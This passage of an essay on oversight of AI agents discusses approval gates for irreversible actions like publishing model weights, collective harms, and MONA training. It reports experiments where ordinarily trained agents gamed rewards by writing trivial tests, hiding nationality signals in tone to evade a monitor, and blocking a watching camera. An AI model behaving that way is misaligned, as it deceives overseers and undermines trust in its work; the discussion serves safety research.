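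Waiting can itself be irreversible. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so a decade spent only on research leaves a worse problem for the next. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn" and concludes that cutting emissions now keeps options open better, although the money spent on cuts cannot be recovered either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, likewise weighs the danger that continues during a pause against the protection that research provides later.

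In the security example, attackers might already be breaking into hospitals through holes that the model could find, and nobody can make stolen medical records private again. If each period of delay does an extra *C* of harm, waiting to learn the truth is worth 8.28 − *C*, which is better than publishing now as long as *C* is below 7.08. Delaying without learning anything is never better than publishing now.

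This is a serious argument for acting quickly, though not necessarily for publishing the model. The company could run the model itself on the free software that hospitals use most and send the fixes to the maintainers. That would close many of the same security holes without giving criminals a copy. It would miss software that the company can't inspect, so delaying the release would still do some harm. But anyone who argues that an irreversible release is urgent should first have to show that no reversible action would achieve most of the benefit.

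### What the gate should do with the proposal

Under the approval table, the gate refuses the agent's request to publish. A refusal at this stage is easy to revisit, unlike a release. But refusal also favours what the company already does, so the gate needs to pass the proposal to someone who can consider it, with the consequences of delay stated on the first page.

The agent can still advise by listing alternatives, finding evidence and drafting the case for and against publishing. It may know more about the model than any one employee. But people may publish because the agent's case is persuasive, and then the agent has effectively made the decision. A second team should therefore write the case against publishing before reading the agent's draft.

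Independent forecasts can add something that neither case contains. Before any discussion, several people with no stake in the release would each write down

- the chance of serious harm
- the first sign of it that anyone could observe, and when
- what evidence could arrive without publication, and how it would change their estimate.

The third answer is the most useful because it shows whether a delay would help. If every forecaster writes "nothing", waiting another six months is pointless, and the decision-makers should approve or reject the action and give their reasons. The probabilities deserve less trust. Forecasters get little practice predicting harm that takes years to appear, and five forecasts from people who have read the same two papers may be little more informative than one.

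The company shouldn't make the final decision alone, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people. If the company bore only 5% of the loss, publishing now would be worth

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 8.80

to the company, more than the 8.28 from waiting for the truth. With these numbers, any company that would bear less than 11.5% of the loss does better for itself by publishing at once, even if everyone else would be much better off if it waited. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt a risky technology at the wrong pace when they don't pay for all the damage.

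A body with authority over everyone affected by an action would have to weigh the whole loss. Some actions have such a body. A data protection regulator can decide about the charity's patients, and an environmental agency can decide about an insect as long as it stays within the agency's country. But a national government has authority over only some of the people whom published weights could harm. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to determine in advance who counts as affected, and that later writers still struggle with this.

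A public body can also be slow, badly informed or close to the industry, and Commey lists political capture among the risks of controlled access. But if each company decides for itself, one release settles the matter for everybody, however careful the other companies are. If 20 companies hold similar models and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

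If no suitable body exists, the best default is to refuse the action and allow an appeal to the nearest authority. Such proposals should be rare enough for reviewers to spend weeks on each one, unlike the stream of approval prompts that wears people out.

### Training an agent on foresight

Training can make an agent's advice dangerous even if the agent is only allowed to advise. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, scores the model's behaviour and adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. If the scores are based on results, they can include only results that arrive before training ends. A release that looks excellent for a month but does harm in its second year would therefore earn a high score.

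Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose scoring each step by foresight instead. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of all its rewards,

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

so a first step can pay off by making a later reward easier to get. MONA trains each step only on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

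where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help in future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones that the overseer can see the point of. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that pays off three steps later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

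In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

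The third was a simple grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watches. The ordinary agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed one block in, as intended. When the researchers let it plan for rewards further ahead, it became more likely to obstruct the camera.

Overseers have to base their approval on prediction. When the researchers based it on actual results in one version of the loan test, using the score a fixed copy of the model got by finishing each task as the approval for the first step, the hidden signals came back. For slow harm, having to rely on prediction is almost an advantage, since there are no results to use anyway. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could commission a research team or open a prediction market, which would be too slow for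 a live decision but feasible during training. However, traders in a market might spot the hidden signal and predict a high score without revealing that it is undeserved.

MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, but not for a single bad step that the overseer likes. This is its main limit, and it matters a great deal for global and slow actions. Publishing weights, for example, is a single step. If the overseer expects hospitals to benefit and doesn't think of the criminals, MONA will train the agent to recommend publication. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage, but this is impossible when the dangerous action can't be divided.

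MONA also keeps an agent from learning good strategies that people can't understand, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder. The experiments used a small model and mostly two-step tasks, and Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. It is best seen as a way to keep an agent's plans within what its overseers can judge, and the gate is still necessary because the overseers can be wrong.

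### Harm from many permitted actions

Some slow, global effects are never reviewed by any authority, because no single action causes them. Climate change is the standard example. Each car journey is harmless by itself. Sunstein notes that carbon dioxide in the air can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall.

Agents could cause something similar with software. Programmers usually build on free packages called libraries. Coding agents at 50,000 companies might each choose the same library for handling dates because it appears most often in their training data. Each choice would be small, sensible and easy to reverse, so every gate would allow it. Five years later, most of the world's software could depend on a library that two volunteers maintain, and one mistake in it could break all of that software at once. Replacing the library would then mean changing thousands of programs that also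 depend on one another.

A cumulative cap doesn't prevent this, because each company counts only its own agents' actions. No company has a reason to choose differently, either. Say each choice saves the company $100 and adds $200 of expected damage, spread evenly over all 50,000 companies. The company that makes the choice bears less than half a cent of that damage. If every company makes it, each saves $100 but loses $200, leaving them $5 million worse off in total.

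Gans describes a slower example, in which language models give people less reason to write the text that models learn from. When an agent solves a programming problem, its user has no need to ask on a public forum, and nobody would want a gate to stop that. But if millions of agents do the same, people may stop posting on the forums, and later models will have less to learn from.

Whoever runs a shared resource usually has to measure the total. The registry that distributes a library can count the projects that depend on it, and a forum can count its new questions. Companies that supply agents can also see patterns across their customers, because one model may make thousands of similar choices. None of them can order the others to change what they do, so stopping a harmful trend may still require a regulator or an industry-wide agreement.

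The supplier can vary its agents' choices without any agreement. If three libraries are equally good, its agents can pick among them at random, so that a fault in one breaks about a third of the programs instead of all. Gans recommends public support for several kinds of AI design for a similar reason, because by the time a dominant design proves harmful, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace it. Variety takes more work to maintain, and it helps only if the alternatives don't share the fault. It doesn't help the forums, where the harm comes from how much the agents do for themselves rather than which option they pick.
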